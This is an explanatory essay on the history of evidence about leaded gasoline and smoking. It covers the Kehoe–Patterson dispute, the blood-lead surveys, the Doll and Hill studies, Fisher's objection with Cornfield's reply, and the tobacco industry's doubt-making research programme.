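Much of the design was good. The doctor who took each man's job history gave him a random number, and almost none of the other examiners knew whether the man had been exposed to leaded gasoline. The factory workers were included to check the method. They were still fit enough to work, so if the tests found lead in them, the tests could detect fairly mild effects.

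The doctors found no clear case of lead poisoning among the 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded gasoline. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a rate of up to about 2%, or one man in 45. This bound applies only to recognisable poisoning in working men whose exposure had typically lasted two years. The study included no women or children.

A more important limit was that leaded gasoline had never made up more than 5% of the gasoline sold in either city. The drivers breathed some exhaust from their own cars, but almost all the gasoline burned around them contained no lead. If everyone switched to Ethyl, the same traffic would put at least twenty times as much lead into the air. The study provided very little evidence about a city like that, because none existed yet.

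### How the caveats lapsed

The committee understood most of this. It wrote that it had studied few people for a short time, and that widespread use of leaded gasoline might create conditions "very different from those studied by us". It warned that even the small amounts of lead stored in garage workers' bodies might eventually cause poisoning in susceptible people, or chronic diseases that were harder to recognise. It said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

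But the report also concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided proper regulations controlled its sale and use. A second conference adopted it unanimously in January 1926, and sales could resume.

The committee had asked for more research because its own study could not detect slow harm, but the follow-up never happened. According to Nriagu, the Public Health Service declined to fund it because the committee had found no evidence of immediate danger, and instead took Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay.

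The regulations were weak too. The Public Health Service drafted them for the states to adopt, with regular blood tests for men who made the compound and checks on a sample of those who mixed it into gasoline. For everyone else, it proposed warning signs at the pump, better ventilation in garages and a concentration limit of about 3 cubic centimetres per gallon. Needleman and Gee write that the manufacturer quickly accepted the limit, which relieved the pressure on government to regulate further. They also report that the committee left out member Charles-Edward Winslow's recommendation to keep looking for alternatives.

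Ten years later the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl gasoline, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe" for motorists and the public. The committee, however, had found only that a small group of men showed no poisoning so far, and it had warned that this might change.

The study, then, was falsely reassuring even though it was careful and candid. It probably also delayed a remedy, since sales had stopped until the committee reported, but the length of the delay is less certain. The Surgeon General had told the first conference that no federal law let his service regulate such a product even if it proved harmful, so a more cautious report could have helped only if companies, states and cities chose to act on it. New York had already imposed a ban. Nriagu thinks the outcome was settled in advance because of the money at stake and the public's faith in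 the car.

### Kehoe's argument

For the next forty years, the companies that sold leaded gasoline paid for almost all the research on it. Much of that money went to Kehoe, who directed a laboratory in Cincinnati that the industry had built and was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation. He argued that leaded gasoline did not endanger the public.

Kehoe first measured lead in workers at the Dayton plant who handled the compound, and compared them with men there who did not. Both groups had lead in their excreta. Henderson and others objected at the 1925 conference that everyone in the building might have been breathing the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted that he needed a better comparison, and went to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from industry and heavy traffic, where he found that the villagers also had lead in their bodies.

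From this he concluded that lead is a normal and natural part of the human body. Because people with ordinary amounts of it seemed healthy, he inferred that the body could cope with those amounts and that poisoning began only above a much higher threshold, which factory workers might cross but the general public would not.

The 1926 committee had drawn a different conclusion from similar evidence. It found lead in drivers who did not use Ethyl, and in ten government laboratory employees in Washington who had no known exposure. It attributed this to accidental contact with lead from other sources. More than 80 of the 191 men outside the lead factories had worked with lead at some time, though usually only a little. Lead was in paint, solder, pipes and pottery, so finding it in everybody did not show that it was natural.

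The lead in the Mexican villagers probably came from their pottery. Needleman points out that they cooked in and ate from dishes containing lead, which Kehoe had measured and dismissed. The villagers were a fair comparison group for people exposed to car exhaust, but their lead levels could not show how much lead a person would carry without any pollution.

Let *N* be the natural amount of lead in a body, *B* the extra amount that everyone absorbs from a polluted environment, and *X* the amount a worker absorbs on the job. The worker carries *N* + *B* + *X*, and a supposedly unexposed person carries *N* + *B*. Subtracting the second total from the first correctly gives *X*, but anyone who takes *N* + *B* to be the natural level wrongly includes the pollution, *B*.

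Suppose *N* is 1 unit, *B* is 99 and *X* is 20. The worker then seems to carry 1.2 times the natural amount but actually carries 120 times that amount. If 100 units already do some damage, both groups suffer it, and a comparison between them shows only what the extra 20 units add. An investigator may find almost no difference and report that the exposure is harmless.

### Patterson's baseline

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident. He was working out the age of the Earth, which he put at 4.5 billion years, from the proportions of different forms of lead in minerals. His samples contained far more lead than theory predicted, and so did his chemicals. He realised that lead from industry was getting into everything, including the instruments used to measure it.

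Clair Patterson built a laboratory with filtered air to keep lead out, had his staff wear gowns and masks, and purified the water and chemicals. Other researchers worked in rooms where lead dust settled on every sample, raising all their readings and blurring the differences between them. In the algebra, this contamination adds a further amount to both groups.

Patterson also needed samples from outside the polluted environment. He and his colleagues studied mummies from before the Iron Age, tuna from deep in the Pacific, and ice from Greenland, where yearly layers of snow preserve a dated record. The Greenland ice showed that lead levels had been rising for centuries, most steeply after about 1940, when leaded gasoline was in wide use.

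In 1965 Patterson published an article arguing that scientists had confused "normal" with "natural". The amounts of lead they called normal were only typical of people in an industrial society. According to Needleman, Patterson showed that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors, while the later chapter by Needleman and Gee gives 600 times. The difference probably reflects later and cleaner measurements, since Patterson kept lowering his estimate of the natural level. By either figure, almost all the lead in Kehoe's baseline came from pollution.

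The journal had asked Kehoe to review the article. He recommended publishing it to expose its faults, and called its author woefully ignorant of biology. He did have one reasonable point, since Patterson had shown that exposure was far above the natural level but not that typical amounts made anyone ill. In the same letter, Kehoe acknowledged that people had changed the mineral content of their own bodies, and argued that the body could adapt to lead. Patterson thought a few thousand years was too short for humans to have evolved such a defence.

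In 1966 Kehoe and Patterson testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen since the Second World War, even though traffic had grown. According to Needleman, more of the early samples than the later ones came from near factories, which alone could have produced the fall. Patterson cited figures from a federal monitoring network showing lead rising in the same city. He also rejected the idea of a sharp threshold, arguing that the body responds to lead by degrees, with classical poisoning at the extreme end.

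Needleman later fought the lead industry over his own research, so he is not a neutral historian of this dispute. But Kehoe's testimony is on the public record. When Muskie asked whether medical opinion agreed that lead did no harm below the level of obvious poisoning, Kehoe answered that few people would be as certain of it as he was.

Because of Patterson's views, the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, which had long funded his work, did not renew their contracts. By his own account, members of his university's board also tried to have him fired.

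### Catalytic converters and the first cuts

Catalytic converters, along with concern about health, led to the first large cuts in gasoline lead. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to reduce carbon monoxide and the gases that form smog. General Motors announced that it would do so with catalytic converters, in which platinum helps turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins the platinum, so cars with converters need unleaded fuel. From the 1975 model year, most new American cars had converters.

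Mielke (2018), in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, states that lead was removed from gasoline to protect catalytic converters, and notes that lead in Arctic snow fell rapidly after 1975. On this view, a generation of research on lead and health had little to do with the first cuts. The rule protecting the converters would have been necessary even if lead were harmless to people.

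The timing supports this for the first year or so. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a separate rule in December 1973 that cut lead in gasoline for health reasons, but the manufacturers sued, and the rule did not take effect until 1976. By then millions of drivers were buying unleaded fuel for their new cars.

The health rule still mattered because converters did nothing about older cars, which would stay on the road for another decade or more. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, describe drafting the rule as young EPA employees. They wanted to cut lead faster than the replacement of old cars would, and to guard against someone inventing a converter that tolerated lead. They also hoped to give other countries a reason to act, since many did not require converters. The rule aimed to reduce lead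 emissions by 60% to 65% between 1971 and 1980.

Their account shows how hard it was to turn measurements into a rule. The first proposal, in 1972, relied on an equation relating lead in the air to lead in people's blood. Critics objected that the studies behind it had not separated other sources, such as food and dust. The EPA dropped the equation and argued that lead from exhaust settled in dirt and dust near roads, where young children swallowed it. Researchers had found lead in such dirt at thousands of parts per million, and newer studies linked lead in dirt and dust to lead in children's blood.

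The agency thought Patterson was probably right, but chose not to base the rule on his work. His findings were hard to connect to any particular limit on lead in gasoline. The industry had also spent years attacking him, and officials feared that if a court rejected his studies, it would strike down the rule too. His influence on the rule was therefore indirect at most, though the hearings at which he testified helped persuade the government that low levels of lead might be dangerous.

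Much of the government opposed a health rule. The federal health department said there was no firm evidence that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. Its doctors were dealing with children poisoned by old paint, and some feared that a campaign against gasoline would draw money away from that problem. An oil embargo had also caused long lines at filling stations, and the industry claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000.

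An appeals court panel set the rule aside in January 1975, but the full court upheld it in March 1976. The judges held that the EPA could act before harm occurred and could consider lead from gasoline together with lead from other sources. The second holding removed an obstacle that Kehoe's approach had created, because the EPA no longer had to show that exhaust alone would poison anyone, only that it added to a dangerous total.

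Converters probably explain most of the fall in 1975, and would eventually have removed nearly all lead from American gasoline without any study of its effects on people. The two rules then worked together, and national totals cannot separate their effects on the later fall. The health evidence sped up the removal. Speed matters because lead affects young children, and a child who grows up before the last old car leaves the road gets no benefit from lead's eventual removal.

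### Milk teeth and IQ

Herbert Needleman, then a psychiatrist and paediatrician in Boston, wanted to know whether lead harmed children who had never shown signs of poisoning. A blood test was a poor guide because it mainly reflects recent exposure, and a child's worst exposure might have been years earlier. Teeth store lead as they grow, so he collected shed milk teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston and measured the lead in them.

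For the main comparison, published in 1979, his team gave detailed tests to 58 children with high levels of lead and 100 with low levels. The testers did not know which group a child belonged to. After adjusting for differences between families, including the parents' education and intelligence, the team found that the high-lead group averaged about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test. Teachers had also rated the behaviour of most of the wider group from which these children were drawn. The more lead a child's teeth contained, the more often teachers reported problems such as distraction and difficulty following instructions.

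The industry called such a difference small, and for one child it is, since scores can vary by that much between tests. But the same loss across a whole population greatly changes how many people have very low or very high scores. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone lost 5 points, about 4.8% would score below 70, and the share above 130 would fall from 2.3% to about 1%.

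A comparison like this cannot prove that lead caused the difference. Children in poor neighbourhoods often have higher lead levels, worse schools and less medical care, and statistical adjustment accounts only for the differences that researchers measured. The evidence against lead grew stronger when other teams found similar effects in other groups of children.

In 1991 two psychologists who had worked as experts for companies in a lawsuit over lead pollution accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Inquiries by his university and the federal government found errors in the paper but no misconduct. Bridbord and Hanson describe the affair as an unsuccessful attempt by the lead industry to undermine the case for regulation. They take it as a reason to base rules on many studies, so that discrediting one scientist cannot overturn a rule.

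### The national blood survey

Between 1976 and 1980, government health workers took blood from thousands of Americans as part of a regular national survey of health and nutrition. Kathryn Mahaffey, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration, had asked for the survey to include lead measurements. The survey happened to coincide with the first cuts in gasoline lead, so it recorded how the lead in people's blood changed as exposure fell.

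Over those four years, the amount of lead used in gasoline fell by about 50%, and the average American's blood lead fell in parallel, by 37%. Manufacturers had argued for years that lead in the air contributed almost nothing to the lead in people's bodies. If that had been true, halving the lead in gasoline would have hardly changed blood lead levels.

A rough calculation shows how much gasoline could have contributed to blood lead. Let *g* be the share of initial average blood lead that came from gasoline, whether inhaled or swallowed with dust. If that part fell in proportion to gasoline lead and nothing else changed, halving gasoline lead would reduce blood lead by *g*/2. Setting *g*/2 equal to 37% gives a *g* of 74%.

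This figure is probably too high, because food manufacturers were also reducing lead in their products and cities were dealing with old paint. But even if these efforts accounted for a third of the fall, gasoline would still have supplied about half of the lead in the average person's blood.

Bridbord and Hanson note that later studies on six continents found a very strong correlation between falling gasoline lead and falling blood lead. Over four years in one country, some other change could have lowered blood lead at the same time. That coincidence is harder to believe across many countries, because they cut lead from gasoline at different times. Air measurements are also consistent with gasoline being the cause. In the United States, lead in gasoline fell by 73% between 1975 and 1984, and lead in city air fell by 71%.

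The survey results arrived as the Reagan administration was considering relaxing the limits on lead in the early 1980s. Joel Schwartz, an analyst at the EPA, used the blood data to show what would be lost if the limits were relaxed. Bridbord and Hanson credit him with saving their rule and with the analyses that led to the complete removal of lead from gasoline.

The most important of these was a cost-benefit analysis that the EPA completed in 1985. Because lead levels in blood closely followed the amount of lead used in gasoline, the agency could estimate how many fewer children would have dangerous levels under a stricter limit. It then put a price on the medical care and special schooling those children would no longer need, and on other benefits such as lower repair bills, since lead corrodes engine parts. The total was well above the extra cost of refining, even without counting a less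 certain effect on adults' blood pressure. The agency cut the limit from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.1 grams, effective January 1986.

Mielke gives part of the credit to Minnesota, whose legislature had petitioned Congress for a ban. He testified for the state in June 1984. His research had found far more lead in the soil of inner Baltimore than in the outlying areas. The petition may well have added pressure, but the EPA needed numbers to choose a limit, and the blood survey let it calculate what each possible limit would achieve.

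Converters are a much weaker explanation for this cut than for the first. New cars already used unleaded fuel, and the 1986 limit applied to the leaded fuel that older vehicles still burned. Without the blood survey, the government might well have loosened the limit instead of tightening it.

Falling exposure also made the harm easier to study. In the late 1970s virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so researchers had no group below that level for comparison. Once there were children with lower levels, studies found effects on IQ at 10 micrograms and even at 5, far below the threshold of 60 that doctors had set for poisoning in the early 1970s. Like Kehoe's, the earlier comparisons had missed these effects because everyone available as a control had also been exposed to lead.

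### The end of leaded car fuel

Congress banned leaded fuel for road vehicles from 1996. The share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between the survey of 1976–80 and 1999–2002. Lead from food and paint also declined, but Bridbord and Hanson regard the removal of lead from gasoline as the main cause.

Other countries took much longer. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, a case study from New Zealand, records that a United Nations partnership launched in 2002 aimed to end leaded gasoline everywhere by the end of 2008. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded fuel for cars, stopped in July 2021, more than twelve years after that deadline. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review published in 2022, confirms that every country has now removed lead from car fuel.

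Small aircraft with piston engines are the main exception. Many still use leaded fuel because it protects their engines from knock and has been difficult to replace safely across an old and varied fleet. In October 2023 the EPA determined that lead from these aircraft contributes to air pollution that endangers public health. But a 2024 law requires American airports that were selling leaded aviation fuel to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless they can offer an approved unleaded fuel that suits nearly all piston aircraft.

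## Smoking: epidemiology and the industry's research programme

Regulators got lead out of gasoline by giving orders to refiners, and drivers hardly had to do anything. Smoking was harder to reduce, because people enjoyed cigarettes and few governments would ban them. The evidence had to persuade smokers to quit, one at a time, or persuade legislators to make smoking more expensive and less convenient.

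The first sign of trouble was a rise in annual deaths attributed to lung cancer in England and Wales, from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought they were just getting better at diagnosing the disease. Others suspected car exhaust, dust from tarred roads, or tobacco. Cars and cigarettes had spread over the same decades, so the trend alone could not show which was responsible.

A few researchers already had evidence against tobacco. In Germany in 1939, Müller compared 86 men with lung cancer to 86 healthy men of similar age, and found that 3 of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of the healthy men. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, a review of the epidemiology, English-speaking scientists rarely cited the early German studies until much later, partly because of the war. In Britain, Ernest Kennaway's analysis of death certificates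 also pointed to cigarettes. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of British smoking policy, explains that the analysis carried little weight because doctors did not yet accept statistical correlation as a way of explaining disease.

### Asking patients about their past

A *case-control study* starts with people who already have a disease and compares their past with that of similar people who do not. It is quick because nobody has to wait decades for the disease to appear. The best-known early example is *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950). Between April 1948 and October 1949, interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals. For each one, they questioned a patient of the same sex and age group who had a disease other than cancer, usually in the same hospital. Doll and Hill defined a smoker as anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day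 for a year.

| Men | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer patients | 647 | 2 |
| Patients with other diseases | 622 | 27 |

The odds that a lung cancer patient was a smoker were 647 to 2, or about 324 to 1. For the other patients, they were 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of about 14. The difference in the share of smokers looks small because nearly every man in London had smoked.

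The table cannot give the risk of lung cancer directly, because Doll and Hill chose equal numbers of men with and without the disease. The odds ratio, (647 × 27)/(2 × 622) ≈ 14, does not depend on that choice. If they had interviewed ten times as many controls, both 27 and 622 would have grown tenfold and the ratio would have stayed the same. When a disease is rare, the odds of getting it are almost equal to the risk, so the ratio suggests that smokers were about 14 times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer.

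That estimate is imprecise because only two of the cancer patients were non-smokers. If two more had never smoked, the estimate would have been 7. The standard 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 to 59.

The amount people smoked provided better evidence. Among the male smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls. Doll and Hill estimated that the risk rose roughly in proportion to the number of cigarettes smoked, using assumptions they admitted were speculative.

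An American study published the same year had similar results. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that 1.3% of 605 men with the main types of lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other male hospital patients. Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 13, though the two studies defined non-smokers differently.

Doll and Hill's interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer, so they might have questioned those patients harder about smoking. But they had also wrongly believed that 209 other patients had lung cancer. If the interviewers had been biased, these patients should have appeared to be heavy smokers too. Instead, their smoking habits resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer.

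Doll and Hill made one mistake similar to Kehoe's. They found no link between smoking and the other diseases in their sample, and inferred that the association was specific to lung cancer. Smoking is now known to cause heart disease, chronic bronchitis and several other cancers, so hospital patients were likely to include a higher proportion of smokers than the general population. Using them as controls probably understated the danger. Kehoe's controls hid nearly all of the harm from lead, but the effect of smoking on lung cancer was large enough to show up anyway.

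### Following people who were still healthy

In a *cohort study*, researchers record people's habits first and then track who falls ill. This avoids the problem that sick people may misremember or exaggerate how much they smoked, and it lets researchers calculate death rates directly. The group must be very large, because even among heavy smokers, fewer than 2 in 1,000 died of lung cancer in a year.

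Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors, whom they could trace easily through professional records, and 34,439 men reported their smoking habits in November 1951. *The Mortality of Doctors in Relation to Their Smoking Habits* (Doll and Hill, 1954) gave the first results, which supported the hospital study. By 1956 the yearly death rate from lung cancer, adjusted for age, was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. Doctors who had quit had lower rates than those who continued, especially if they had stopped ten or more years earlier.

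The study continued until 2001. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) examined 13 types of cancer that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had said smoking could cause. Eleven were significantly related to smoking among the doctors, and the other two had caused only a few deaths.

In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 men for 44 months. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at 10.7 times the rate of non-smokers, according to the figures reanalysed in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (2014). In a later study, Hammond matched 36,975 smokers with non-smokers who resembled them in age, religion, education, drinking, exercise, nervous tension and many other traits. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports that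 exactly one man died of lung cancer in 122 of the pairs, and that he was the smoker in 110 of them.

The American Tobacco Company compared disease rates in its own workforce, which smoked heavily, with rates in the general population and found no excess deaths. But the general population includes people too ill to hold a job, so workers usually look healthier than average whether or not they smoke. The company's researchers also did not know which workers smoked. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a study of how official committees judged the evidence, notes that the American government's expert committee dismissed this work in 1964 for "major defects". The committee had seven other cohort studies, which together showed a lung cancer death rate 10.8 times as high in smokers as in nonsmokers.

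### Fisher's objection

These studies were observational, because nobody could ethically assign people at random to smoke for thirty years. Smokers might therefore have differed from non-smokers in some other way that caused the cancer. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics who had worked out why random assignment matters in experiments, pressed this objection harder than anyone.

Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. The historian Robert Proctor nevertheless suspects that Fisher was naive, not dishonest, according to the blog post *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022). Fisher's argument was serious, and his motives do not show that it was wrong.

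In letters collected in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, Fisher (1959) suggested two other explanations for the link between smoking and lung cancer. The early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke for relief, or an inherited trait might incline people both to smoke and to develop the disease. The first is hard to believe, because most patients had started smoking decades before they had symptoms. The second was harder to dismiss. Doll and Hill had written in 1950 only that they could not think of a common cause.

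In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), Fisher offered evidence from male twins in Germany that genes affect smoking. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 12 of 51 identical pairs, who share all their genes, and in 16 of 31 non-identical pairs. Critics replied that identical twins may copy each other more. Fisher then obtained data on another 53 identical pairs, mostly women. Only 4 of the 27 pairs separated at or soon after birth differed in their habits, compared with 5 of the 26 pairs who grew up together. This answered the critics well, but Fisher had no evidence that the genes that influence smoking also cause lung cancer.

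Fisher also exploited an oddity in Doll and Hill's results. Among smokers, 62% of lung cancer patients said they inhaled, compared with 67% of the controls. Fisher remarked that anyone who blamed cigarettes should also believe that inhaling protects against cancer. The Spectator, a British weekly, reported this to general readers in 1958 and said he had turned defence into attack. But Doll and Hill had reported that the difference became insignificant when they compared the lung cancer patients with everyone else they had interviewed and allowed for age and sex.

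His other puzzle was that lung cancer had increased faster among men, although smoking had increased more among women. The delay between smoking and cancer explains this. *The Biology of Cancer*, a book review (Peto, 1976), summarises the usual model, in which lung cancer incidence rises with the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started smoking. Someone who has smoked for 40 years would then have 16 to 32 times the risk of someone who has smoked equally heavily for 20. Women took up cigarettes about thirty years later than men, so in the 1950s few had smoked long enough for the full effect to appear.

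### The reply to Fisher

The best reply came from Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the National Institutes of Health, and five co-authors, including Hammond and Wynder. They asked how strong an inherited trait would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, rather than trying to show that no such trait existed.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that some trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. A share *p*₁ of smokers have the trait, and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers. The risk among smokers, divided by the risk among non-smokers, is then

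[1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₁] / [1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₀]

This ratio can never exceed *p*₁/*p*₀, however large *k* is. If only people with the trait got lung cancer, each group's cancer rate would be proportional to the share of its members who have the trait. If others can get the disease too, the two groups' rates will be closer together.

If a trait, rather than smoking, explains why smokers have nine times the risk of lung cancer, it must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If half of all smokers have it, no more than about 5.6% of non-smokers can. The trait must also multiply the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold, because it cannot produce a risk ratio larger than its own effect. Among the British doctors, heavy smokers had about 24 times the risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be at least 24 times as common among them.

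Meeting both minimums is not enough. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) gives a stricter formula and applies it to a risk ratio of 10.73 for smokers. A trait that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk of cancer by 10.73 could produce a ratio of at most 5.63. Both numbers would have to be about 21 to account for the full 10.73.

Nobody knew of any trait like this. It would also have had to be rarer in people who gave up smoking than in those who continued, since their risk was lower. And genes cannot explain why deaths rose fifteenfold in 25 years, because a population's genes hardly change that quickly. Fisher answered that he had never meant to explain the rise. But he then needed a second unknown cause for it, whereas cigarettes could explain both the rise and the difference between smokers and non-smokers.

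Geneticists have since found variants on chromosome 15 linked to both smoking and lung cancer, so Fisher was partly right. Wang, Broderick and colleagues (2011), in *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk*, found that each copy of a risk variant was associated with smoking about one extra cigarette a day. They argue that the variant raises the risk of cancer by making people smoke more. Others think it also has a direct effect. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, cite an estimate that, at a given level of smoking, people with two copies have 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of people with none. Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, this direct effect could not make smokers' risk much more than 1.7 times that of non-smokers.

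A large difference between groups does not always prove a cause. Zhang and Small give the example of Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes. In 1976 he and a colleague reported that terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C lived about 210 days, compared with 50 for similar patients who did not. Randomised trials later found no benefit. Doctors had probably declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill at an earlier stage, an obvious possibility that Pauling had not ruled out. Researchers studying smoking had spent a decade looking for such an explanation, in several countries and with two different study designs.

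In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues accepted that some questions needed more research but concluded that the evidence was already sufficient for public health measures. Korteweg had suggested a similar standard in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations* (1956). He wrote that mathematical proof would never be possible, so people should act once there were strong indications against smoking and other main causes had become highly improbable.

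### The industry's research programme

Tobacco companies wanted the evidence against smoking held to a standard that nobody could meet. Late in 1953, Wynder, Graham and a colleague reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice gave many of them cancer. Newspapers covered the story widely, and tobacco shares fell. In mid-December the heads of the main American companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The firm advised them to sponsor research instead of simply denying that smoking caused cancer.

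On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that the statistics linking the two could apply equally well to other features of modern life. The companies promised to put health before business and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

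The committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research, spent roughly $300 million over four decades. Its first scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist who had once led the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. An advisory board of independent scientists chose most of the grants, and many of the recipients did good work. But much of the research was on the basic biology of cancer, heredity and viruses, and was unlikely to show whether cigarettes were dangerous. In a survey of the council's grant holders around 1990, the great majority of those who replied said that smoking causes lung cancer.

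Real research could help keep the question open in several ways. Each new grant let the companies say scientists were still investigating. The companies never said what result would convince them, so no result could end the inquiry. Studies of other causes, such as heredity, gave spokesmen something true to mention when smoking came up. According to a question-and-answer article from the period reproduced in *Diagnosis* (2022), Little objected that Hammond and Horn had failed to allow for sex, personality and previous infections. Their study included only men, so the objection about sex hardly applied.

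Company files show that people in the industry privately accepted a link between smoking and lung cancer. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research and concluded that it tended to confirm the link for heavy smoking. In 1958, three British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories, including some belonging to tobacco companies, and reported that all but one of the people they met believed that smoking in some sense causes lung cancer. A 1969 document from Brown & Williamson contains the phrase "Doubt is our product". In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described its approach over nearly twenty years as a "holding strategy" that included creating doubt about the health charge without denying it, and encouraging scientific research as the only way to settle the matter.

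In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler drew on many such documents when she ruled for the US government in *United States v. Philip Morris*. She found that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, and that the research body had served this purpose. She also described "special projects" that industry lawyers helped select, often with lawsuits in mind. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

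The programme probably delayed remedies, though it is hard to say by how much. Cigarette consumption per American adult fell in 1953 and 1954, then climbed to a record of about 4,300 a year in 1963. Most people had heard of the cancer link by 1954, but only about four in ten told Gallup that they believed it. The companies' campaign is one likely reason among several. Smokers were addicted and had reason to hope the scientists were wrong, and many switched to filtered brands, which companies promoted using low tar figures from smoking machines. Governments also liked the tax revenue. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) puts the share of British men who smoked in 1950 at 80%, so ministers there had little to gain by offending them.

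### From the 1964 report to the tobacco treaty

In 1957 the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, publicly accepted that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but few policies changed. His successor, Luther Terry, appointed a committee of ten experts and let the tobacco companies object to any proposed member. Its report, the Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health*, published in January 1964, concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men and called for "appropriate remedial action". The committee had done no new studies, but it added a judgment that the industry could not easily call biased.

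The first law that followed was weak. From 1966, it required cigarette packs to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", but it also stopped the Federal Trade Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements for several years. Companies also used the label in court to argue that smokers had known the risk. For four decades they paid no damages to any smoker who sued.

From 1967, radio and television stations that carried cigarette advertisements also had to broadcast anti-smoking messages free of charge, and consumption was falling. Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, starting in January 1971. As an unintended result, most of the free messages stopped too, and consumption rose slightly for a few years.

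Restrictions on smoking in public places relied on newer evidence. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that in Japan, non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had higher rates of lung cancer than those married to non-smokers. Later studies put the increase in risk at about 20% to 30%. Cornfield's argument is little help with an increase this small, because a fairly weak hidden factor could produce it. The case depended more on the existing knowledge that the same smoke caused cancer in smokers. It was still politically powerful, because the people harmed had not chosen to smoke.

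Lawsuits by American states won concessions from tobacco companies that individual smokers had been unable to win. In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They also stopped advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, and closed the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. A separate settlement with Minnesota that year helped open millions of pages of internal documents to the public. The companies passed the cost on to customers by immediately raising the price of a pack about 45 cents, so the settlement worked much like a tax.

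In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco products. The law banned most flavoured cigarettes and descriptions such as "light". It also required large pictorial warnings, but company lawsuits kept them off packs for more than a decade. By 2009 most other countries had joined the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. The 2003 treaty commits members to measures including higher taxes, advertising limits and smoke-free public places. The United States signed it but has never ratified it.

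### Information, prices and bans

According to the US National Health Interview Survey, about 42% of American adults smoked cigarettes in 1965, and about 10% did in 2024. The British figure for 2024 was about 11%. *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort*, a commentary published while Doll was still alive, credits his group's early findings with a large influence on the decline in smoking. That is the commentary's opinion, and the decline had several causes, many of them overlapping.

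The best evidence that information reduced smoking comes from comparing groups who paid the same prices. Doctors gave up smoking sooner than most other people. American graduates smoked about as much as everyone else in the early 1950s, but they quit faster over the following decades and now smoke far less. Higher prices are unlikely to explain this, since graduates could better afford them. The economist Kenneth Warner estimated in 1977 that consumption per adult would have been 20% to 30% higher in 1975 without the campaign against smoking. Single events such as the 1964 report seemed to reduce consumption by only 4% or 5%, and only temporarily. The sustained publicity had a larger effect, though Warner's estimate for the whole campaign also includes the policies that went with it.

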